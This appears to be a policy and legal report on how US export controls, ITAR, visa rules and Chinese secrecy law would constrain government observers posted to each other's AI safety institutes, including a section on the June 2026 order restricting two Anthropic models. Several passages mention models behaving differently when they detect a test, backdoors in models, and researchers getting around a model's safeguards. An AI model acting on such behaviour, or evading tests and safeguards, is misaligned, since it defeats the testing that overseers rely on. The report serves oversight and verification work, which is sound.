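# Export controls and national security laws that bar foreign observers from national AI laboratories

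## What a foreign observer at an AI safety institute would do, and which laws apply

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone design a biological weapon. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in late 2023, and China launched its self-described counterpart in February 2025. A government would send an embedded observer to work inside another country's institute for months and report back on what happens there.

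The United States and China have not announced any plan to post observers at each other's AI safety institutes. They have a Super Intelligence Dialogue, in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Hosting an observer would go much further, and would run into export controls, entry and clearance rules for government laboratories, and China's laws on espionage, state secrets and data.

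### What the observer is for

The observer would check whether work that a government declares as safety research really is safety research. The declaration alone proves little, because the tools for testing a model can often be used to build one too. For example, evaluators can run a model through two hundred hacking exercises with an automatic scorer to learn how far it gets into a protected network. A developer can use the same exercises to train a model to hack better, by rewarding it each time the scorer reports success. A published summary might not show which of the two was done.

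RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats this dual use as a persistent problem for cooperation on safety. It cites one encouraging precedent, which is that the United States shared the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, even with the Soviet Union. But unlike the lock, which does not increase a bomb's power, a good hacking test can make a model more dangerous.

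An observer working inside the institute could often tell testing from training by finding out who receives the scores, whether the exercises go on to a training team, and what happens to the copy of the model after the test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft US-Chinese agreement (2025), has each country run its own verification effort and protects satellite imagery and signals collection from interference, but neither method would reveal a test plan on an office computer. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede that many of the ideal technical tools for checking compliance are not yet feasible, and argue that physical access can often replace them. Posting an observer to a testing institute extends their reasoning about data centre inspections to people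 and paperwork.

It would be easier for each country to test its own models and share its findings than to host foreign observers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours this "parallel" approach, in which neither side makes its safety measures conditional on the other's. That leaves little to verify, so an observer would create a lot of legal trouble for a modest gain in understanding. The case for observers becomes strong only when one government holds back because the other has promised to.

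Even then, the observer would see only one institute. A secret programme in another city would not show up in its logs, and an observer at the American institute would learn only indirectly about the models that companies train on their own premises.

### How this differs from the evaluators that AI companies invite

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. They assess its models and safety practices under contract, and the company decides what they may see. Anthropic is giving six employees of METR, an independent research nonprofit, access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. That access excludes user data, legal data and information on model architecture, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors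 on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will place six people there for four months, with access to selected unreleased models and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but complained that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

A government's observer would report to a foreign ministry or a security council, mostly in private, and would check a state's conduct. The host could not choose a friendlier observer from a list of vendors unless the agreement allowed it.

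Both arrangements raise the fear that an outsider will carry information to a rival. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that the companies worried evaluators would do this with proprietary information, and that they discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators at work. An observer from Beijing in Maryland, or from Washington in Shanghai, works for the rival. An ordinary non-disclosure agreement cannot protect the host as it would a company, because the observer's job is to report home.

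### The host bodies

The American host would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI and remain within NIST (NIST, 2025). CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still more familiar.

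CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. The agreements also support testing in classified environments. A foreign observer would learn the most from these sessions, but an American security officer would be least willing to share them.

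A Chinese observer would also find colleagues assessing Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessments of "adversary" systems and of possible backdoors in them among the centre's functions, and the centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Beijing might reasonably wonder how much of this is safety testing and how much is intelligence on a competitor. An observer could help answer that question, but any intelligence role would also give the centre a reason to exclude the observer from many of its meetings.

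The U.S. centre is a small and unsettled host. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that it was allocated $10 million a year, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked staff to report to the White House informally. Without new published reports, a foreign government can learn less about the centre's work from outside, and it is hard to say who at the centre could make a six-month commitment to an observer. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, has about eight times the budget.

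China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), is a network of existing institutions. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, found that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not appear to be built to test frontier models itself.

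A year later, CnAISDA's members were more visibly doing testing. At a CnAISDA workshop in Shanghai in July 2026, the computer scientist Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua University team's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and a researcher from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presented a scale for rating the maturity of safety practices. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), the account by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, still describes CnAISDA as a collaborative network and a platform for dialogue. So the Carnegie finding seems to hold for the association, while its members do the evaluation work.

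An American observer would therefore have to enter a member's building. The eight founding institutions include two universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory looks like the most informative choice because it both does safety research and trains its own large models, so the observer could inspect the boundary between the two within a single organisation. For the same reason, it may be the least willing to host an observer.

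### Two observers and their tasks

This section uses two hypothetical observers. The Chinese observer is an evaluator and Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, whom the Chinese government posts to CAISI for six months. The American observer is a NIST evaluator and US citizen who spends six months at a CnAISDA member institution such as the Shanghai laboratory.

Each observer starts by reading test plans, which set out the model, the tasks, the number of attempts and the safeguards that evaluators will switch off. An observer who sees only the scores cannot judge whether the test was serious. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

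Next, each observer watches a pre-release evaluation and reads the model's outputs and logs. The logs are essential for AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that an agent can end up with the correct flight booking but make a huge mistake along the way, which only the full sequence of steps reveals.

It is less clear that an observer would need to handle model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. An observer might want to confirm that the model under test is the one the developer later releases, but comparing cryptographic hashes may be enough. These are short strings computed from the weight files that show whether two files are identical without revealing their contents. A sensible agreement could probably leave out the weights.

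Finally, the observers send notes home.

### Four points at which law can stop them

The first stage is entering the country. Under the US Immigration and Nationality Act, a consular officer must refuse a visa to anyone the officer has reasonable ground to believe is coming to violate laws on espionage or on the export of technology or sensitive information. The government can waive the export ground for a temporary visitor, but not the espionage ground. China's Exit and Entry Administration Law bars visas for foreigners who might endanger national security or interests, and lets the authorities refuse without giving reasons. If both governments want the posting to happen, they can get past this stage, provided the visa officers know that the observer's work will be lawful. Whether it will be lawful depends on the later stages.

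A visa alone does not give an observer access to a laboratory. The Chinese observer also needs NIST's permission to enter its premises, and a security clearance to attend any classified session. The American observer needs an invitation from the host institution, which would be unlikely to accept a US federal employee for half a year without approval from higher authorities.

Once an observer is inside, the law limits what staff can show them. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules for civilian technology with military uses, showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil can count as an export to that person's country. Much of what CAISI holds also belongs to companies, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. Even a willing CAISI director therefore could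 not simply open the files to an observer. In Shanghai, the obstacle might be state secrets or other data protected by Chinese law, and a foreigner may have trouble learning in advance which documents are protected.

The observer then has to take their findings out of the country, because an observer who can't report anything is useless to the government that sent them. The Chinese observer's report can be an export from the United States even if CAISI was right to show them the material. The American observer would be taking information out of China and giving it to a foreign government, which is close to what counter-espionage law exists to prevent.

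Both observers also remain subject to their own country's laws while abroad. If the American explains a controlled testing method to colleagues in Shanghai, that can be an export under the EAR. If the Chinese observer reveals too much when answering a question at CAISI, Chinese secrecy law still applies when they return home.

### Who can lift an obstacle

The same prohibition can be easy or nearly impossible to remove, depending on the kind of legal instrument that contains it.

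| Layer | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress passes it and the President signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee passes it |
| Regulation | A department or agency issues it under powers from Congress | The State Council (the cabinet) issues administrative regulations; ministries issue rules below them |
| Executive direction | The President issues an executive order to agencies | The State Council issues decisions; the Communist Party leadership gives directions outside the formal ranking |
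| Case-by-case discretion | An official grants a licence, visa or site permit | A ministry, bureau or host institution approves one visit or one transfer |

An instrument lower in the table cannot override one above it. The renaming of CAISI is an example. The President ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the order as covering official communications and non-statutory documents, so the wording of statutes stays the same. Similarly, a President who wanted a Chinese observer at CAISI could order the Commerce Department to use all its discretion in the observer's favour, but could not order it to ignore an act of Congress.

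The statute often leaves officials wide discretion. In export control, Congress delegated the detail to the executive branch. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the EAR and can license a particular release to a particular person. Congress also freed BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and wait for comments, so BIS can change the regulation quickly too. But officials can withdraw a licence about as easily as they grant it, and an observer whose posting ends in its second month can verify very little.

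In China the Standing Committee can also suspend parts of a statute in a limited area for a limited time. In 2013 it let the State Council suspend approval requirements in the foreign-investment laws for three years inside Shanghai's new free-trade zone. It could conceivably do something similar for one laboratory. A quiet instruction from the leadership would be faster and would probably get the American observer into the laboratory, but the law would remain in force, and the observer would have little to cite in their defense if a security officer later decided to apply it.

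## The US deemed-export rule

The deemed-export rule determines which files CAISI's staff may open in front of the Chinese observer. Part 734 of the EAR, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, defines exports to include both taking or sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. If a CAISI evaluator explains a controlled technique to the observer over lunch in Maryland, the evaluator has exported it to China. A wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

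### Technology, source code and release

The EAR's glossary, part 772, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It can take any form, including a drawing, a formula or a spoken explanation. A conversation about whether AI agents are getting harder to supervise is not technology, because it doesn't help anyone make or run a particular item. Source code is a program as programmers write it. Object code, the compiled version that a machine runs, falls outside the deemed-export rule, though sending it abroad is still an export.

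A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in speech or writing. Walking past a rack of servers is not a release, because the observer learns nothing about how to build them, but seeing a circuit design on a whiteboard in the same room would be. *Above EAR99*, guidance from Berkeley Lab, an Energy Department laboratory, gives lab notes, user manuals and research meetings as examples of where releases occur.

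Berkeley Lab also warns that letting a foreign national use controlled equipment can be a deemed export if it conveys enough "use" technology. That threshold is high because Part 772 defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has read the "and" to require all six. The observer could therefore probably run an evaluation on a controlled server without receiving "use" technology for it, although some entries on the control list cover operation alone.

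Anyone who supplies a password or decryption key knowing that a release will follow needs the same authorisation as for the release itself, so CAISI could not avoid the rule by giving the observer a password and letting them log in alone.

The destination of a deemed export depends on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. For example, BIS treats releases to an Indian citizen who becomes British as exports to the United Kingdom, even if the person keeps Indian citizenship. According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or US permanent residents. China could therefore avoid much of the rule by sending a Chinese-born evaluator who has since become a citizen of a country friendlier to the United States.

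It would help only with what the observer sees, though. A report sent to Beijing is an ordinary export to China, whatever passport the observer holds. Encrypting the report doesn't solve this. The EAR exempt unclassified data sent under end-to-end encryption, but not if it is intentionally stored in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

### The test, step by step

To find out whether a CAISI employee may show something to the Chinese observer, a lawyer would work through six questions.

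1. Is the item subject to the EAR? Almost everything in the United States is, apart from items that another agency controls exclusively, such as defence data under the State Department.
2. Has someone published it, or does it come from fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish? If so, the EAR do not apply.
3. What is its classification? The Commerce Control List gives each listed item a code, with a letter for its type: D for software, E for technology. Anything else that is subject to the EAR goes by the label "EAR99".
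4. Does that classification need a licence for China? Each entry gives reasons for control, such as national security or chemical and biological weapons, and a chart shows which reasons apply to which countries.
5. Does a licence exception cover the release?
6. If no exception does, would BIS grant a licence?

Most office paperwork passes the fourth question because it is EAR99, and EAR99 items usually need no licence for China. The main risk is part 744, which adds licence requirements based on who receives an item and how they will use it. For example, BIS requires a licence for anything subject to the EAR that goes to a Chinese military-intelligence body. An observer from a science ministry would therefore be much easier to host than one whose reports go to the army's intelligence staff, and the agreement would need to name who will read the reports.

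Few exceptions would let a Chinese citizen receive technology on the list without a licence. The general exception for restricted technology covers a group of countries that does not include China. The exception for cybersecurity items excludes government recipients in China, and an observer on official business would almost certainly count as one. Another covers international inspectors under particular arms-control arrangements. The exception for US government agencies looks more promising, and it affects whether NIST needs a licence at all.

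The host would apply for a licence, following BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). For national security items going to China, BIS's stated policy favours civilian uses and civilian recipients, and presumes denial where the item would contribute materially to weapons systems. BIS refuses chemical and biological technology that would contribute materially to chemical or biological weapons. The policy doesn't fit an observer well, because checking a safety test is a civilian purpose but the recipient is a government with an army, and officials would have to guess where the information ends up.

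The Departments of Defense, State and Energy can also review an application to BIS and object to it, and an unresolved dispute can go to the President. The rules allow 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to him, which is about half of a six-month posting. CAISI would have to describe the material and get its licence before the observer arrived, so the licence could hardly cover a test that nobody had yet planned.

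### Research that the host means to publish

The exclusions for published information and fundamental research are the observer's best legal route, because material they cover is not subject to the EAR. Published information is unclassified technology or software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, such as on a public website, in a library or at an open conference. CAISI can therefore discuss a public benchmark with the observer without an EAR license.

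The exclusion for fundamental research also covers unpublished work. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If a CAISI team is developing a better way to measure whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and plans to publish it, the observer can read the drafts and discuss the statistics.

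A federal laboratory usually has to clear its papers before releasing them, but this does not remove its research from the exclusion. The EAR allow prepublication review of work by federal scientists under any appropriate system that their agency devises. A sponsor may also review a paper solely to check for proprietary information that it supplied.

CAISI's most interesting work, on unreleased models, would often fall outside the EAR's exclusion for fundamental research. If CAISI has agreed with a developer to keep certain results confidential, those results don't qualify. Government-funded work under specific national security controls qualifies only once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. The exclusion also doesn't cover controlled material that goes into the research, so a developer's private design document stays subject to the EAR even if CAISI uses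 it to write an open paper.

The intention to publish also has to be believable. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, as the Associated Press reported, and this makes it harder for the centre to claim that it intends to publish a given draft. If it resumed regular publication, an observer could lawfully see more without any change to the regulations.

NIST's work on standards offers another route. The EAR exclude certain technology and software released for developing or applying a standard, including procedures for checking that a product conforms to it, if the standard is public or the participants intend to publish it. An observer could plausibly sit in a CAISI working group on how to test models. The gain is modest because, apart from some cryptography and spacecraft items, the exclusion covers only EAR99 items and those that BIS controls solely for anti-terrorism reasons, and China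 can usually receive both without a licence already.

### The observer's tasks under the test

The observer could probably read a test plan, because little in it is information necessary for making or operating a controlled item. The attached questions and answer keys are riskier. Evaluators often keep them secret so that developers cannot train on them, and the key for a biology test might contain a working method for producing a dangerous pathogen. Entry 1E001 of the control list covers technology for producing listed pathogens and toxins, and exporting it to China requires a licence. CAISI would have to remove the answer key before showing the observer the plan.

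Scores are even easier to share, because no one can learn how to make a toxin from the fact that a model answered 70% of questions correctly. So the observer can take the scores home, but will have trouble taking the logs, which are more useful.

The logs of a chemical or biological evaluation contain the model's full answers. Many will be vague, wrong or copied from a textbook, and are unlikely to be controlled. Correct, specific answers are harder to classify. The control list's general note on technology applies to what is "required" for a listed item, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled characteristics. A missing production step might meet that standard, but a general account of how bacteria grow does not.

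The more alarming an evaluation result is, the more likely the rule is to bar a foreign observer from seeing it, which is a problem for verification. To judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, an evaluator asks an expert whether it would help someone build a weapon, and an export lawyer would ask the expert much the same question. CAISI could freely show the observer the logs in which a model failed, but might have to withhold the ones that led it to call the model dangerous.

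Cyber evaluations raise a different form of the problem because their output is often code. The control list covers software specially designed to generate, deliver or control "intrusion software" (entry 4D004) and technology for developing intrusion software (part of entry 4E001), but not every program that breaks into a computer. A log in which an agent finds an old, public flaw in a practice network probably doesn't need a licence, but one in which it writes a new tool for controlling compromised machines may contain source code that does. The technology entry allows people to report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, but it doesn't clearly allow a report to a foreign ministry about what an American model can do.

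The evaluators' own source code is mostly less sensitive. Some of it is already public, including Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. Private code that only sends tasks to a model and records the answers is probably EAR99, but the tools inside a hacking exercise need a separate check.

The American observer in Shanghai has to apply the same test to anything they explain to colleagues or bring on a laptop. The choice of host also matters, because BIS can put an institution on its Entity List and require a licence to provide it with anything subject to the EAR. In March 2025 BIS listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that trains and tests models. An American posted to a listed institution would need a licence even to share unpublished EAR99 material, but not to share published methods.

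### Whether a model's answer can be a controlled export

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that an AI model's answer can be controlled technology under existing law. The definitions depend on what the information can be used for, not who produced it, so a missile guidance schematic is controlled whether it appears on a chat screen or a blueprint. That reading seems correct, because the EAR's definition of technology doesn't require a human author.

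The article reports tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a specialist in defence export rules. The institute asked public models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one weapons category that would probably count as controlled defence data. The tests were a proof of concept, and nobody built the items to check the answers. This gap is significant because a confident but useless answer may not be information necessary for making anything. However, CAISI often tests models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so its logs are likely to contain more of this material than the institute found.

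Just Security gives three reasons why a model's answers do not always count as published, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no public source contains. The sources may not all meet the legal tests for publication, which differ between civilian and defence rules. And an answer to one user is not available to the public, even if anyone could have asked the question.

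The last reason is weakest when an answer repeats a public document, because the information is already published. It is stronger when the answer is new. The test under the EAR is whether someone has made the information public, and a model's ability to produce it on request does not meet that test. The argument about synthesis is harder to judge. A model that lists ten published steps in their published order has added little, but one that works out which of fifty published methods are compatible may have supplied the hard part. No published rule specifies how much combining is enough. According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department has given authoritative guidance on model outputs.

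CAISI would have to deal with this even without a foreign government's observer. Just Security notes that AI companies face the same risk when their foreign employees use internal models that lack the public version's safeguards. It recommends technology control plans, which many universities and defence contractors already use. Under such a plan, the company screens and trains staff, logs their use of the model and restricts access to sensitive areas. CAISI could adapt this by having a cleared colleague check each log before the observer opens it, but this would weaken the observation because the institute being observed would choose what the observer sees.

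Sampling might help. The observer could choose log numbers at random, and CAISI would have to release each log or explain in writing which control applied. An independent expert whom both governments trust could check some of the refusals. This would make it harder to use export control as an excuse for hiding something else, though the observer still would not see the contents of the worst logs.

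### Defence data and China

The State Department runs a parallel system for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The ITAR's counterpart to the EAR's "technology" is "technical data", which covers information for designing, producing or operating items on the US Munitions List. CustomsMobile's *Release* reproduces the ITAR's definition of release, which closely follows the EAR's. Technical data can be released through visual inspection, speech, writing or the use of passwords or keys.

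The ITAR are stricter than the EAR about nationality. Under the EAR, only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency counts, but Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A Chinese-born observer with a newer British passport would therefore still be subject to the ITAR's restrictions on China.

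For China, those restrictions mean that the State Department refuses licences for defence items and technical data as a matter of policy, and most of the ITAR's exemptions don't apply. Congress also suspended such licences for China by statute after the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. The President can lift that suspension by reporting to Congress that doing so is in the national interest, which would remove part of the legal barrier. A licensing officer cannot remove the barrier.

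An AI safety institute may handle weapons data without expecting to. The Munitions List includes nerve agents and certain military biological agents, and a serious chemical evaluation may well involve asking a model about them. An agreement would do better to exclude the observer openly from that work than to depend on a licence that the State Department is very unlikely to grant.

### Whether NIST needs a licence to show its own files

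The EAR contain no general exemption for federal agencies. Part 772 defines "person" to include government agencies, so NIST, like a company, needs authorisation to release controlled technology to a foreign guest. This applies even though the Commerce Secretary oversees both NIST and BIS, the licensing office. That shared oversight should make an application easier to arrange, but the other departments can still object.

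However, NIST might not need an individual licence. Licence Exception GOV, in section 740.11 of the EAR, lets US agencies export items for their own official use, or to carry out a programme with a foreign government that is authorised by law and that the President controls by other means. Since the EAR define a deemed export as an export, the exception appears to cover technology that CAISI shows to an official observer under an agreement between the two governments. NIST would then not have to predict, in a licence application, every document the observer might see.

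Even on this reading, the exception does not override other statutes or administrative rules, and it gives no permission under the ITAR. The EAR also do not allow licence exceptions for some of the most sensitive items. BIS might not accept an ordinary executive agreement as enough to make the programme "authorised by law". The safest course would be for BIS to confirm in a written opinion, before the observer arrives, that the agreement is enough, or to add a paragraph to the exception that names the observer programme.

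Developers would still have reason to worry. A developer that gives its model to CAISI is not exporting it, because CAISI is an American agency inside the United States. But if one of the developer's engineers briefs a meeting that the Chinese observer attends, the briefing is a separate release by the engineer. Just Security notes that civil liability for export violations is strict, so the developer could face a penalty even for an unintentional violation. CAISI depends on voluntary agreements, and developers might send it less if they thought an observer made every meeting a legal risk. An amendment to the exception would therefore have to cover developers as well.

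### The control on model weights

For a while, BIS had a specific control on closed model weights, classification 4E091, which it created in January 2025 as part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also set worldwide limits on advanced chips. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the classification covered the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computer operations. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria, but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

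The classification excluded published weights and any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most heavily trained published model. It also excluded closed models built on published weights if the extra training used less than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher. The threshold for control would therefore have risen as companies released larger open models. A related rule, section 734.9(l), extended US jurisdiction to weights that companies trained abroad on certain controlled chips.

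Exporting 4E091 weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial for most countries. Mondaq also describes an exemption for deemed exports to permanent employees, but the Chinese observer works for a foreign government and would not have qualified.

The control never operated as BIS had planned. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would later rescind it. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect and removed it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that both 4E091 and section 734.9(l) were removed.

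A closed model's weights therefore no longer need a licence for China merely because the model is very large. If they fit no other entry, they are presumably EAR99. This is surprising given how closely American officials guard them, and it seems to make access to weights easier for an observer than access to a single dangerous log.

The weights remain subject to the EAR despite the removal, because the regulations cover anything in the United States unless an exclusion applies, and the exclusion for published information does not cover secret weights. The rules on military-intelligence recipients and weapons uses still apply. The Trade Secrets Act does too, because if CAISI holds the weights at all, it usually does so on behalf of a company. A model built specially for a weapons system could also fall under the ITAR.

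It also reopens the question of whether the deemed-export rule covers model weights. The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, and weights do not clearly belong to any of these categories. They resemble object code because a machine runs them, but they also contain the results of the developer's training. BIS had chosen to treat them as technology, which is what the letter E in 4E091 denotes. Without that entry, a lawyer could argue that letting the observer look at weights on a screen in Maryland releases nothing that the rule covers. Taking a copy to China would still be an export.

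The November rule does not seem to change the deemed-export test itself. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists its main changes: a licence requirement for chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, new requirements for five countries, and tighter rules on chip designers. None of these alters what counts as a release or how citizenship determines the destination. The new country requirements add nothing for Chinese citizens, but they cover technology for advanced chips, so they might affect citizens of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil who work with it in the United States. They would not if BIS exempts deemed exports, as it did in earlier chip rules.

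An observer who only types prompts into a model on CAISI's computers is in a better position than one who handles the files. Prompting does not give the observer the model's weights, though the answers may still contain controlled technology. BIS had previously advised that supplying computing capacity is a service outside the EAR, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but the new rule departs from that advice for advanced chips in data centres.

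BIS could restore a control on weights quickly. It filed the November rule for public inspection on 16 November, put it into force three days later, and took public comments only afterwards. The Commerce Department might not make the decision itself. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule, so an observer programme would need support in both. The government can also block access to a particular model without a general control on weights, as it did in June 2026 when it barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

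## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. It lifted the order 18 days later. The department used an is-informed letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells a named company that a specified transfer now needs a licence, so it did not have to amend any regulation. The letter applied to Britain's AI testing institute as well as to anyone in China. A similar letter could cut off a foreign observer's access to a model at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

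### From release to lifting

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and gave only a small group of partners access to Mythos 5, which had fewer, for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg saw a copy, and its account appears in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere.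 Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

Under the EAR, "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and protected refugees, so the order was slightly narrower than the ban on "foreign nationals" that most reports described. It still covered Anthropic's foreign staff, as the company noted that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans.

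Checking passports at login would not have been enough anyway. As National Law Review pointed out, many companies build such models into other software, which can send requests on behalf of foreign employees who never log in to the model. A foreign observer at CAISI could cause such a breach by using an office tool that calls the model in the background.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that partly restored access to Mythos 5. It removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of listed organisations at more than 100, including government agencies. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce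 Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he lifted the requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. DW, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. By its own account, the company also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, warn quickly of serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. It had also trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report.

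Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, so whatever settled the dispute evidently did not keep foreign nationals out. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to meet the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals.

Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. If a Chinese observer had been posted there in June, colleagues would have spent part of the month testing a model that the observer could not lawfully use, and their results may have influenced whether the ban continued. The department could reasonably have refused to show the observer that work, even though the observer would have had good reason to want to see it.

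### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited a section on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on such technologies. The statute gives the example of informing a person that a licence is required, so Congress evidently expected the department to use letters.

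It is less clear that the department had first followed the Act's process for identifying emerging technologies, which provides for agencies to work together, with public notice and a chance to comment. Lutnick signed the order three days after the models were released. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, wrote to him about this. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, asks whether he followed that process before treating the models as emerging technology and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

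The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which allows BIS to require a licence for particular exports when it sees too great a risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies, or support their work, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, accepted that the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws gave this concern some factual basis. But it knew of no precedent for using such a rule to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

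A government lawyer could reply that diversion often runs through third countries, so a control that applied only to China would be easy to evade. That might justify restrictions on some customers in other countries, but it is a much weaker reason to require a licence for a British government tester or a Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff.

This objection would not help the Chinese observer much, because China is on the list and the observer works for its government. A British observer would have a better argument. BIS could cite the same rule in a letter that covered only Chinese officials, and that letter would have a stronger legal basis than the June order did.

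### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the models are controlled technology, the department must still show that letting someone use them is an export. Under the ordinary deemed-export test, something counts as a release only if it reveals technology or source code to the foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* emphasises that a Fable user types a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. The essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing.

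BIS had also addressed a similar question in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, they support the view that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on the opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived. But an advisory opinion answers one company's question about its own facts, and BIS can change its position, as it later did for advanced chips in the November rule.

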